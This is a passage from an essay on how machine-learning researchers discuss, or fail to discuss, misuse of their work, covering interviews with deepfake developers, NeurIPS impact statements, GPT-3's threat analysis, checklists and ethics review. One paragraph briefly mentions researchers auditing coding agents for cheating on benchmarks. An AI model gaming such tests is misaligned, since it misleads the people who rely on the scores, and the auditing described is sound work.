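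Douglas also suggests that short delays may add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. His remaining doubt is about taking part in collective wrongdoing. Many people think they should limit their carbon emissions even though their own share has no noticeable effect on the climate, and a scientist might refuse to join a dangerous line of research for the same reason. That reason applies even if someone else would publish the work, but it doesn't show that refusing would prevent any harm, so it won't persuade people who care only about results.

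Sometimes the replacement for an abandoned project could be worse. The deepfake project's leaders complained about a rival project whose page linked directly to a pornography site. If they had shut down their own project, some users would presumably have moved to the rival. This is a good argument for staying in the field and trying to set a better standard, but it doesn't support staying without taking precautions.

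The argument that someone else will publish the same work anyway can justify publishing if another group really is about to do so and nobody could use the time gained by waiting. A researcher can check whether another group is close by looking at recent preprints and talking to colleagues. Even when this justifies publishing, the researcher could still warn the people at risk or leave out a detail that legitimate readers don't need.

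### Control over open code

The most detailed evidence on this reason comes from the same deepfake project. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven men who developed the software, helped to run its forums or used it to make videos. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken a public position on ethics, so the interviewees had probably thought about misuse more than most. They had good reason to, since a 2019 study that the researchers cite found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the people shown.

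One project leader said, "We've got very limited control." The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, copy and change the software for any purpose, and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Developers who use open licences give up control by design, which Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) calls "kind of the point". Changing the licence later would have required the agreement of many past contributors, some anonymous.

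The leaders had also considered technical restrictions, such as a filter to block pornography or a hidden watermark to identify the videos as fake. They decided against them because anyone could remove the restriction from the code and publish a new version. They feared that users would then move to a community with no ethical rules. One participant contrasted this with apps that process photos on a company's server, where the company can filter what people upload, which a developer can't do once the code runs on a stranger's computer.

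All of this is true, but it describes the situation after the leaders had made their choices. They had picked the licence when they rewrote the software, and the one who complained about limited control had taken part in that decision. They could instead have offered the program only through a server. One moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", because it would lose free help and ideas. That may well be right, but it is an argument about how control would harm the project, which implies that some control was possible.

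Although the leaders said they could do nothing, they published a statement against unethical uses, refused technical help to anyone who wanted to make pornography, and banned people who asked for it. Users took these rules seriously. One participant thought that a built-in restriction "would stop a lot of people already", since most people who want to make such videos aren't skilled enough to remove it. The leaders were also more reluctant to act than the licence required. One of them sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He admitted that he could arguably ban them, but he tried not to look, because the reports helped him improve the software.

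Some of the pressure came from companies that hosted the project or helped people find it. Google removed the project from search results, GitHub put the code behind a login page, and Discord banned some of the project's members. One leader said that the public statement was a response to such measures, and GitHub made a code of conduct one of its conditions for removing the login page. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes another case, in which GitHub took down some models entirely after users flagged them. Enforcement was uneven, and copies of deleted code can survive elsewhere, but the companies influenced how the developers behaved.

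Widder and Nafus found that people also disclaim control when their code isn't open. Their interviewees saw AI development as a supply chain, in which general research and tools at the top pass through many people before becoming finished products at the bottom. They believed that control over harm increases towards the bottom, where uses are more specific. Yet people at each level expected someone at another level to deal with the problem. An engineer in the middle, who assembled demonstrations of machine translation, said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead near the bottom, whose company built virtual reality services for defence clients, was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

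A mistake near the top of an AI supply chain may also be hard for others to fix. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues find in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that these chains lack the practices that would make faults easy to isolate and correct. Still, Widder and Nafus don't think their interviewees were making excuses. The translation engineer seemed to regard his remark as a statement of fact, and some others wanted more say than they had. One wished his employer would tell him where people used his software and for what.

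Widder and Nafus recommend that developers ask what their choices make easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. One team had built tools for face detection, which finds faces in an image. The team removed the parts that would have made it too easy to adapt the tools for facial recognition, which identifies the people in the image. Anyone determined could still train a recognition model, but it would take more work. Another interviewee preferred to offer downloads only to people who had registered an email address, because then "we know who they are". Neither measure would stop a skilled attacker, but both could deter people with less skill or more to lose.

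Developers often ask users not to misuse their models. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined 265 documents that accompany openly shared models. The documents mostly describe ethical problems and restrict how people may use the model. Few suggest ways to reduce the risk, and most of those suggestions are too vague to act on. A written restriction takes the developer almost no effort, and it does little to stop a user who intends to break it.

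Lack of control can justify giving up on a measure that would achieve nothing, such as trying to recall code that thousands of people have copied. It is a weak excuse before release, when the developer still chooses the licence, the features and how others get access.

### Time and pressure to publish

Researchers also mention a lack of time and incentive, though they rarely present it as a justification. "We all have a tendency to try to move fast," an assistant professor told Do and colleagues, and stopping to think about consequences delays results. Academic careers depend on publications, which thinking about misuse doesn't produce. A full professor worried that junior colleagues didn't have "enough oxygen to think about these issues". A university researcher in Widder and Nafus' study said that conference audiences don't ask about ethical steps and "just want to see your result". An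 interviewee at a company had no working hours set aside for responsible AI and no instructions from above to worry about it.

This probably explains much of the inaction, including why people accept the other reasons without checking them. It may even justify a doctoral student's decision not to do a long study of possible misuse, which would be expensive and which the student may not be qualified to do. It is a much weaker reason not to have a first conversation about misuse, which took the drug researchers five minutes.

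## What authors wrote when NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020

Researchers gave these reasons in private interviews. In 2020, many also had to write publicly about the effects of their work, because NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in every submission. The statements in the 1,898 papers accepted that year show what authors published when organisers told them to consider harms as well as benefits. NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions and published only the accepted ones, so this record leaves out most of the authors who faced the requirement.

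### Length and opt-outs

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) extracted the impact statement from every accepted paper and measured its length by computer. The mean was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example, so many may have concluded that one paragraph was enough.

To find out how many authors used the exemption for very theoretical or general work, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 statements, 10% of the total, as opt-outs. Some were hard to classify, such as one whose authors wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. Between 7% and 11% of papers opted out, depending on how the 74 ambiguous cases are counted, and the differences between fields were much larger than that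 range.

| Subject area | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Theory and optimisation supplied 17% of the papers but roughly 43% of the opt-outs. Even so, three quarters of the theory papers did not opt out, although the rules allowed them to. Some later descriptions are harsher than these numbers justify. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites Ashurst and colleagues, among others, for the claim that researchers "often opt out" of such statements or provide only minimal content. Only one in ten papers opted out, so "often" is an overstatement. The complaint about minimal content has more support, since 19% of the statements ran to 60 words or fewer.

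Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their study that an impact statement's length is a poor guide to its quality. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers written entirely in China. This difference could reflect language as well as attitudes to ethics, because NeurIPS papers must be in English and people tend to write less in a second language.

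### What the statements covered

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative". Only 37% of statements contained any synonym of "limitation". They call the method a crude proxy, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a technique's use in hospitals, without using a positive word. "Positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning, as in "false positive".

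Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 impact statements and labelled the recurring ideas, both the kinds of impact and the way authors expressed them. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand why a model produces a given output) each came up in 10%, and labour and misinformation each in 6%.

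Most of these concerns were already research topics in machine learning, so authors had terms for them. People outside the field might have listed different ones. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) covers 1,580 later ethics statements from language-processing papers and includes a survey of laypeople and professionals. The laypeople put more weight on socioeconomic effects than the professionals did, and also raised existential risks.

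Many authors in the sample played down harm or left it out. Some did not discuss negative effects, some wrote that there were none, and others added a brief caveat after describing benefits. In 9% of the sample, authors gave the theoretical nature of their work as a reason to expect no impact. One denial was based on the work being "not a radical new capability". Researchers also made this small-contribution argument in interviews, and it is flawed because small improvements add up.

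Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, found bolder denials of harm among 35 papers posted as preprints before the conference. One team conceded that its method might fail and confuse engineers, but was certain that it "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". Others judged the benefits of foundational research to be far greater than the risks "lying further downstream". Boyarskaya and colleagues object to balancing harms with unrelated benefits. For example, a better public dataset does not help a person robbed by a fraudster who used a model trained on it.

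Other authors said they didn't know what impact their work would have. One group called its work "primarily theoretical, making its broader impact difficult to ascertain". Boyarskaya and colleagues counted such admissions as an encouraging sign but also warned that acknowledging uncertainty can be a pitfall. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (2020) helps explain why. It separates several kinds of uncertainty about future impacts and points out that researchers can reduce some of them. Nobody can know what laws will govern voice cloning in ten years, but an author can find out whether criminals already use it. An author who writes only that impacts are "difficult to ascertain" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

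Few authors assigned responsibility for mitigating harm. In 24% of the sample, they named who should be responsible, and in 7.3% they left this open. In the preprints, authors commonly passed responsibility to people downstream. One group wrote that whether its work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users", and mentioned "some engineers" who might deliberately abuse the algorithm. Boyarskaya and colleagues noticed that authors attributed bad intentions to users and never to developers. In misuse, the bad intentions are the user's by definition, but before publication the author is often in the best position to make misuse harder.

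### How often authors mentioned misuse

Bias and unreliable models can do harm without anyone intending it, so the figures above are weak evidence about misuse. Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues counted the statements that discuss misuse. The best substitute for the whole conference is a word count by Ashurst and colleagues, who found "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times across all 1,898 statements, compared with 403 times for "privacy".

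Fewer than 6% of statements contain the word "malicious". The share would be 6% if each use came from a different paper, but some authors repeat the word, and it appears three times in the GPT-3 paper's statement. "Misuse" is not among the 30 most common words that Ashurst and colleagues associated with effects on society. The last word on that list appears 202 times, so "misuse" presumably appears no more often than that, and in at most about 11% of statements.

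These counts can be too low or too high. An author can describe misuse without either word, by writing about "bad actors", "nefarious" purposes or deepfakes, and "malicious" often refers to attackers the paper is meant to defend against rather than to people misusing the paper. The word "privacy" offers a rough check on the method. It appears 403 times, so at most 21% of statements could contain it, and Nanayakkara and colleagues found the theme in 19% of their sample. The match may be luck, because repeating the word raises the count and discussing privacy in other words lowers it.

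Nanayakkara and colleagues found that malicious actors were a recurring theme in the coded sample, but they gave no number. Their nearest figure is the 6% for misinformation, about 18 statements, and not all misinformation is deliberate. Their description of brief closing caveats matters more here, because a program that counts words treats a half-sentence about malicious users the same as a careful analysis of who those users are and what they want.

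For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), four researchers examined the impact statements in NeurIPS 2020 papers on adversarial machine learning, which studies how to fool, corrupt or steal models and how to prevent it. At least two of them read each statement, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In 23 of the 88 statements (26%), authors named a security harm, most often that adversaries could use the published attack. In 43 they mentioned no negative impact, and in 58 they mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work.

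An attacker can use a published attack as it is, so these authors had an unusually direct route to misuse to consider. It is striking that only 26% raised a security harm, although many of the papers were about defences, which offer less to abuse. That share is still well above the 6% ceiling for "malicious" across the conference, which suggests that authors mention misuse more when their subject already involves an attacker.

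In 38 statements, the authors assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, and they rejected this in only eight. Yet someone may attack a facial recognition system to avoid persecution, and a government can use a published defence to stop them. Military funders supported 32 of the 91 papers in the full set, and the authors generally didn't discuss how funding might affect their work's impact.

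Few of the statements also mention surveillance. The subject comes up 79 times, so at most 4% of statements could include it, although computer vision was the largest applied topic that year, with 96 papers. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), an analysis of more than 40,000 computer vision papers and related patents, found that when an institution's papers led to patents, it was normal across the field for most of those papers to end up in surveillance patents. Most papers never lead to a patent, so this finding can't be applied to NeurIPS as a whole. It is also doubtful whether such use counts as misuse. A company that patents a tracking system and sells it to the police is using the research in an ordinary commercial way, which authors will overlook if they look only for malicious strangers.

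### Two words and 4,337 words

The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. It alone raised the average for language-processing papers from 223 words to 340. About 600 of its words concern misuse, and the rest deal mostly with bias and energy use.

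Brown and colleagues assessed misuse with a method from computer security, which treats risk as a combination of an attack's likelihood and the damage it would do. They first listed possible misuses: misinformation, spam, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords), abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and invented stories for manipulating a victim. Many of these depend on people who can write convincingly, so a good text generator makes them easier to carry out. The researchers had found that people struggled to tell several paragraphs of GPT-3's writing from a human's, which they called "a concerning milestone".

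Next they considered who might misuse the model. To track people with low or moderate skills, they monitored forums and chat groups where users discuss fraud, malware and misinformation. They had seen much discussion of misuse after OpenAI first released GPT-2, the previous model, in spring 2019. Since then they had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments, and the discussion rose and fell with media coverage. Highly skilled groups, such as those working for states, don't discuss their plans openly, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in operations. The analysts judged that language models might not be worth a large investment for such groups, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were better than existing ways of producing text.

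Brown and colleagues ended their analysis with incentives. Phishing is popular because it is cheap, and language models could make it cheaper still. But a disinformation bot that is coherent 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. They concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not immediate", but that this could change with much more reliable models, which they expected researchers to build eventually.

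Readers can criticize this reasoning more easily than "Not applicable" because they can see the evidence behind the verdict. Its weakness is that it used people's reactions to GPT-2 to reach a verdict about publishing a much stronger model. A year later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) examined how GPT-3 could be used for disinformation. It concluded that such a model may substantially reduce the work of writing disinformation while extending its reach and possibly its effectiveness. Both findings can be true, since a tool can be useful to criminals before they adopt it. A lack of known cases is therefore weak reassurance about a new capability.

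The misuse passage also doesn't describe any safeguards already in place. Brown and colleagues wrote that they hoped to work on the problem through mitigation research, prototyping and coordination with other developers.

Few authors could have matched this effort. The paper had 31 authors and, according to its list of contributions, one did the threat analysis and another edited and challenged the policy sections. A doctoral student can't monitor criminal forums for a year, but parts of the method take very little time, such as separating skilled from unskilled users, asking what currently limits each group, and stating what would change the conclusion. Three sentences on these points would fit easily into a statement of average length.

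### Why so many statements were thin

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers how they had approached writing impact statements. They circulated an anonymous survey through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media and received 50 responses, 74% of them (about 37) from people who had submitted to NeurIPS. The survey's percentages are rough because the sample is so small, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply.

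Most submitters finished their statement in under two hours, and nearly half took less than one. About 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than 75% believed that reviewers did not consider the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 43% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement. Some were openly dismissive. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote, and another admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it."

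Prunkl and colleagues proposed several causes for weak statements, drawing mainly on experience with ethics boards and grant applications. The survey supports some of these causes better than others. It fits well with their suggestion that effort went unrewarded, since most respondents who had spent under an hour on their statements still had their papers accepted. The organisers had also promised not to reject a paper over its statement alone, although they did reject a few on ethical grounds.

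Lack of guidance is also a plausible explanation, since 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped. Authors clearly had different ideas of what NeurIPS wanted. According to Ashurst and colleagues, some considered only effects on their technical field, some wrote about reproducibility, and some considered only whether there would be immediate impacts, for instance within six months. But Prunkl and colleagues warned that very prescriptive instructions could produce boilerplate, and one survey respondent expected statements to become "pro forma" once authors could look up earlier ones for inspiration.

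Prunkl and colleagues also thought that impact statements were hard to write, especially for general methods. The high opt-out rate among theory papers supports this, but almost half of the submitters surveyed didn't find the task challenging, perhaps because a superficial statement can be written in an hour.

The evidence is weakest for pressure to stress benefits. Prunkl and colleagues argued that employers may want to avoid legal or commercial trouble, and that researchers are inclined to view their own work favourably. Researchers opted out of writing a statement for 7% of papers written entirely in industry and 11% of academic papers, but the industry figure represents only eight papers, and a company could influence what its staff write without stopping them from writing a statement. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that some authors may have written positively because they misunderstood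 the question, since funders also ask for "broader impacts" and usually want applicants to describe benefits.

Some researchers did find the exercise worthwhile. Among the survey respondents who supported the requirement, some most valued the thinking it prompted, and one wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". About 16% looked for outside help. Boyarskaya and colleagues found preprints whose authors gave concrete examples of harm, such as lost work for people who label data online, or considered the risks of their own proposed remedies.

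These benefits are real but limited. Prunkl and colleagues had hoped statements would help people anticipate harms, act on them, reflect, and coordinate with others. Ashurst and colleagues found evidence only of reflection and coordination. The study by Nanayakkara and colleagues can't show whether anyone changed a project, because the statements describe completed research.

### What a statement reveals about its author's reasoning

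A statement may leave out misuse because its authors never thought of it, considered it and judged it negligible, or preferred not to draw a reviewer's attention to it. The text doesn't indicate which reason applies, so the low counts for "malicious" and "surveillance" don't measure how many researchers had failed to think about misuse.

A mention of misuse is better evidence, but it shows only that someone on the team could name the misuse by the deadline. Most respondents spent so little time on their statements that a mention may reflect a single afternoon's thought after months of work. Details that take effort to obtain are more revealing. Brown and colleagues could describe criminal forums only because someone had been reading them, and their observations went back to 2019, before NeurIPS announced its requirement in early 2020. OpenAI's staff had therefore begun thinking about misuse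 before the conference asked them to, so their statement, the most thorough of the year, is poor evidence that the requirement caused such thinking.

Even the poor arguments in the statements are informative, because authors chose to include them. The arguments "too theoretical", "nothing radically new" and "it depends on the users" closely match what researchers told interviewers. Researchers also readily admitted in interviews that they lacked time, but that reason is not among the themes that Boyarskaya and colleagues drew from the preprints. Authors wrote for reviewers who could affect their careers, so a statement is better evidence of the reasons they thought acceptable than of the reasons that guided them.

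## Checklists and optional statements since 2021

About nine in ten papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2020 discussed their work's effects on society. In 2021, when NeurIPS encouraged this discussion but no longer required it, the share fell to 32.9% (768 papers), according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). The median discussion in the main text was 113 words long, slightly shorter than the year before.

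Their program searched each paper for phrases such as "societal impact", so it could miss discussions that used other words. To check, they read a dozen of the 1,566 papers the program had not flagged and found no discussion in any. That sample is very small. If one in five of those papers had contained a discussion, a random dozen would still have had a 7% chance of including none. Even then, the true share of papers with a discussion would be below half.

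### Who authors thought could prevent harm

Liu and colleagues read 231 statements, a random 30% of the total. They noted whether authors seemed to think they could foresee or prevent harm, and whom those authors held responsible for it. In 33 statements (14%), authors mentioned adversarial, malicious or nefarious users. Only a third of accepted papers had a statement, so the share among all accepted papers is about 5%. Authors repeatedly mentioned deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and at least one paper mentioned biochemical weapons.

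The researchers read such passages as expressing a lack of control, as if harm were inevitable once a malicious user appears. This reading may be too harsh on some authors, since naming a malicious user is also the obvious way to comply with a request to discuss misuse. It fits other statements better, such as one in a paper on video that people could use the approach "for a variety of purposes beyond our control". A further category, with 41 statements (18%), covers harm from using a method outside its expected setting. It includes some misuse, but also accidents, such as running an image-cleaning model on a kind of noise it wasn't built for.

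When authors held someone responsible, they often named the practitioners who would apply the method, and asked them for "caution" or "care" with little further guidance. Some named their whole subfield. One group made the small-contribution argument, acknowledging that clustering methods raise problems of fairness and privacy but expecting their own paper to add nothing "beyond what is already known". Others left the problem to future research.

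Few authors offered a mitigation, although the NeurIPS ethics guidelines asked them to discuss one. They proposed one in 26 statements (11%) and had already carried one out in five (2.2%). The published example of a completed mitigation is an algorithm that needs less computing power, which reduces environmental damage but does nothing against misuse. Some proposals stated a goal without suggesting how to reach it. One team, whose method could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, wrote that people should ensure it "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts".

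Liu and colleagues worry that writing these statements could backfire, because authors who write that the effects of their work are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but the study examined only finished statements, so it can't show whether writing them changed anyone's beliefs.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review in 2021, and 96 of its reviews, covering 50 papers, are public. Another 215 papers went through ethics review and were rejected, not necessarily on ethical grounds, and their reviews stayed private. The public reviews cover fewer than a fifth of the papers involved, and probably not the most troubling ones.

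Ethics reviewers mostly wanted authors to write more. They recommended adding material in 64 reviews (67%) and removing it in six (6%). In 49 reviews (51%) they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while in 26 (27%) they made recommendations about mitigation. Some of the mitigation recommendations also only called for extra text. For example, one reviewer of a paper that demonstrated a privacy attack thought the authors should ideally publish a defence at the same time, but would accept a fuller discussion of possible protections. A few reviewers went further, including one who recommended removing an example attack from another paper.

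Reviewers sometimes excused a paper because its whole subfield had the same problem. In one paper on a type of image generator, the researchers had admitted that people could use it maliciously. Their ethics reviewer replied that the concern didn't seem "particularly unique" to this kind of model and shouldn't prevent acceptance. In 14 reviews (15%), the reviewer described the problem as one shared across the wider field, though some of these reviewers still wanted the authors to address it. It would be unfair to reject one paper for a risk that hundreds share, but if every paper on image generation gets this reply, no author in the subfield has to do anything about deepfakes.

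Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions each time. Agreeing took little effort when the suggestion was to add a paragraph. Organisers checked the changes before acceptance only in the rare cases where acceptance depended on them.

### How the current NeurIPS question works

A "yes" to question 10 of the NeurIPS checklist means only that the paper discusses the work's effects on society somewhere, however briefly or vaguely.

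Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) reproduce the guidance for this question alongside their own answers in *ML-AutoResearch*. The guidance lists disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of malicious or unintended use. Authors should consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. They need to mention only direct paths to harm if their work is what the organisers call "foundational research and not tied to particular applications". Those who choose "no" or "N/A" still have to explain why their work has no effect on society or why the paper doesn't address it.

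The guidance on mitigation is weaker. Authors who identify a negative effect "could also discuss" remedies, such as restricting access to a model, publishing defences along with attacks, or monitoring for misuse. In 2023, NeurIPS told its ethics reviewers that submissions "should" discuss how to mitigate any risks they identified.

### Three answers from 2025 and 2026

Checklist answers differ considerably across three recent papers on AI that carries out or checks research. The version each group posted online includes the completed checklist.

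Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether language models can find mistakes in scientific papers, using 83 papers with 91 known errors. For question 10 they chose "N/A" and wrote, "We don't see negative societal impact in this work." Any harm from this benchmark would probably be modest, but someone could use such a tool to make many false accusations against a scientist, since only 6.1% of the errors that the best model reported matched a known error. They themselves warn in the main text that false alarms can waste substantial time and labour. For question 11, on safeguards against misuse of released data and models, they answered "yes" but described how they handle the copyright of the papers in their collection, which is a different problem.

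*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a vaguer "yes". The paper tested how well coding agents could improve scientific models on 20 benchmarks. In an appendix paragraph, the researchers name the main risk as the transfer of stronger automated methods to "less benign domains", but they don't say which domains. As one mitigation, they sensibly chose public tasks whose outputs are not directly dangerous. Their other two mitigations, hiding the test data from the agents and auditing the agents for cheating, protect the scores and would not hinder a malicious user.

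Zhong and colleagues answered "N/A" on safeguards because, in their view, the data and code present no risk of misuse. Yet the appendix describes stronger methods as the risk, and the released code includes sets of instructions that raised the average improvement by one agent, Claude Opus, from 10.4% to 20.1%. The release may still be harmless, since a capable user could write similar instructions, but they don't make that argument.

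Cai and colleagues gave the most specific account. They trained agents to do machine learning research, and they warn in an appendix that malicious actors could repurpose such an agent to build surveillance tools, generate convincing deepfakes or find weaknesses for cyberattacks. The first two are among the examples in the NeurIPS guidance. They don't estimate how much the agent would help with any of these. To mitigate the risk, they ran their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. This protects other computers during the experiments, but someone else with a copy of the agent could run it outside the sandbox.

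They too answered "N/A" on safeguards, saying they weren't currently releasing any high-risk models. That is a fair answer for a paper whose code was not yet available, but it would need to change if they later released the trained agents.

Three papers are too few to tell which kind of answer is most common. But counting "yes" answers would be a poor way to measure thought about misuse, because it would treat a mention of "less benign domains" the same as a list of named harms.

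### The stock sentence at ICML

A reader could refute the flat denial by Son and colleagues with one good example, but the stock text that ICML lets authors copy into their impact statements is almost impossible to refute. Authors who use it acknowledge that consequences exist and give only their opinion that none is worth mentioning. Readers can't tell whether those authors considered misuse and dismissed it or never thought about it.

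The text is accurate for a proof about how fast a training algorithm converges, and it means the authors don't have to invent far-fetched dangers. It would be much harder to defend in a paper on voice cloning. In its 2024 guidelines, ICML told authors to consider "possible harms through intended use or misuse" and gave a direct path to negative applications as an example of what to discuss. It also asked reviewers to take these guidelines into account.

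Liu and colleagues studied only NeurIPS, so their figures don't show how often authors use the ICML text. Because its wording is fixed, a computer could easily count its uses, and a count by subject would be the most useful. Frequent use would be unsurprising in optimisation theory, but in speech or image generation it would suggest that authors were skipping the question.

### Statements in music and language research

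Music research allows a comparison between optional and compulsory statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from two conferences and 25 prominent papers on music-generating AI.

At the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), authors could add an ethics statement on an extra page, so it took no space from the rest of the paper. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) had one. In six of these, the authors only reported approval from an ethics board, and in two more they saw no issue or described their data. That left 29 papers (22%) that discussed ethical implications. Copyright infringement came up in 13 of the 29 and the loss of jobs in eight. Five mentioned the imitation of voices, the clearest case of misuse among the concerns raised. Five out of 133 is few, but many music papers have nothing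 to do with voices.

The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an ethics statement. Among its 2024 and 2025 papers that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks, 49 of 50 included one. Most statements were a single paragraph about matters such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few went deeper. They followed the instructions, which listed those topics and ended by inviting anything else that "helps ethically situate your research". Some authors discussed wider ethical questions elsewhere in the paper, so the statements understate what they had considered.

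Of the 25 prominent papers, 13 had an ethics statement. Two of these statements mentioned voice imitation and two mentioned copyright. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of raising copyright at all, as 20 of the 25 papers had at least one author from industry. That would fit how few statements mentioned it, but they didn't ask the authors. In one paper, the authors argued in the statement that their collection of about 50,000 songs from Spotify was legal.

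Language-processing conferences use a checklist with more examples of direct attacks. In it, ACL Rolling Review lists papers on stealing models or data as a privacy risk and adversarial attacks as a security risk. The organisers of EMNLP 2025, a major conference in the field, also decided to publish the completed checklists of accepted papers as appendices. They hoped authors would think more carefully if others could see their answers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Publication could also discourage authors from admitting that their work is easy to misuse.

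The statements collected in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* are a good source on what NLP researchers worry about when they write a statement, but they can't by themselves show how many authors wrote nothing.

### Comparing the formats

| Papers | Rule | Share with a statement | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged, within the page limit | 33% | 113 words (main text) |
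| ISMIR 2024 | Optional, on an extra page | 28% | 148 words |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Compulsory | 98% | Not reported |
| 25 prominent music AI papers | No common rule | 52% | 147 words |

When a statement is compulsory, nearly everyone writes something, but authors tend to write about whatever the instructions list. Extra space alone is not enough, as most ISMIR authors left the free page unused. Only willing authors write optional statements, and even their statements are usually short. Everyone answers a checklist, but the useful information is in the justification and the passage it refers to.

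Barnett and colleagues recommend requiring an extra page, due a week before the paper, and giving authors good examples to learn from. They think the NeurIPS checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy. The NIME statements suggest that a compulsory page could easily have the same effect unless its instructions include specific questions about harm.

These figures can't show whether researchers have become more or less willing to discuss misuse, partly because the authors who write optional statements are self-selected. Suppose that 100 authors must all write a statement, and 14 mention misuse. The next year statements are optional, and only 33 of 100 authors write one, of whom 10 mention misuse. The share of statements that mention misuse has risen from 14% to 30%, but the number of authors who mention it has fallen from 14 to 10.

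In the 2020 sample, 9% of statements cited the theoretical nature of the work as a reason to expect no impact, compared with 7.8% in 2021. These similar percentages don't show that the reasoning stayed equally common, because theorists had to write something in 2020 but could leave the statement out in 2021. As a share of all accepted papers, the 2021 figure is about 2.6%.

Comparisons between fields are even weaker, because music researchers and optimisation researchers face different risks and each research team classifies statements in its own way. For example, the finding that 14% of NeurIPS statements mention malicious users comes from people reading the text, while the nearest figure for all the 2020 statements comes from an automated word count.

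The fall at NeurIPS from about 90% to 33% is much better evidence of a real change. Both figures cover all accepted papers at the same conference, one year apart, and the drop is too large for search errors to explain. It shows that many authors stopped writing statements when they no longer had to, but not whether they stopped thinking about misuse. To compare the formats fairly, a conference could assign them to authors at random. NeurIPS has run experiments on its own procedures before, such as reviewing some papers twice in 2021.

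## Whether ethics review changed the research

Ethics review could affect research more than a checklist, which authors can satisfy with a sentence or two, because someone outside the team reads the paper and the conference can refuse to publish it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested this by following flagged ICLR papers after rejection or withdrawal. In 83% of the cases they could trace, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures the reviewer was concerned about. The study is weaker evidence about what effect review had, because some authors who made changes may have done so for unrelated reasons, and some may have abandoned projects without anyone noticing.

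### Conditions for acceptance at NeurIPS

NeurIPS ran its first ethics review in 2020. Its 22 ethics reviewers assessed only papers that had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. A conference has the most influence over authors at this stage, when it is about to accept their papers. Thirteen papers qualified, and the conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, as Prunkl and colleagues report.

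*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the organisers' description of those conditions. Some authors had to thoroughly revise their impact statements to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly. Others had to make changes such as removing problematic datasets. Only the second kind of condition affects the research, and the organisers didn't say how many papers it applied to. The blogger also complained that outsiders couldn't tell why the conference had rejected the four papers. The authors might have broken professional rules, or the reviewers might have disliked the research questions.

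In 2021 NeurIPS extended ethics review to all flagged papers, including those with little chance of acceptance. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and other organisers, calls the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". Besides asking for more discussion, ethics reviewers sometimes wanted new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the code. The conference accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eventually passed. It rejected another because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final version was due.

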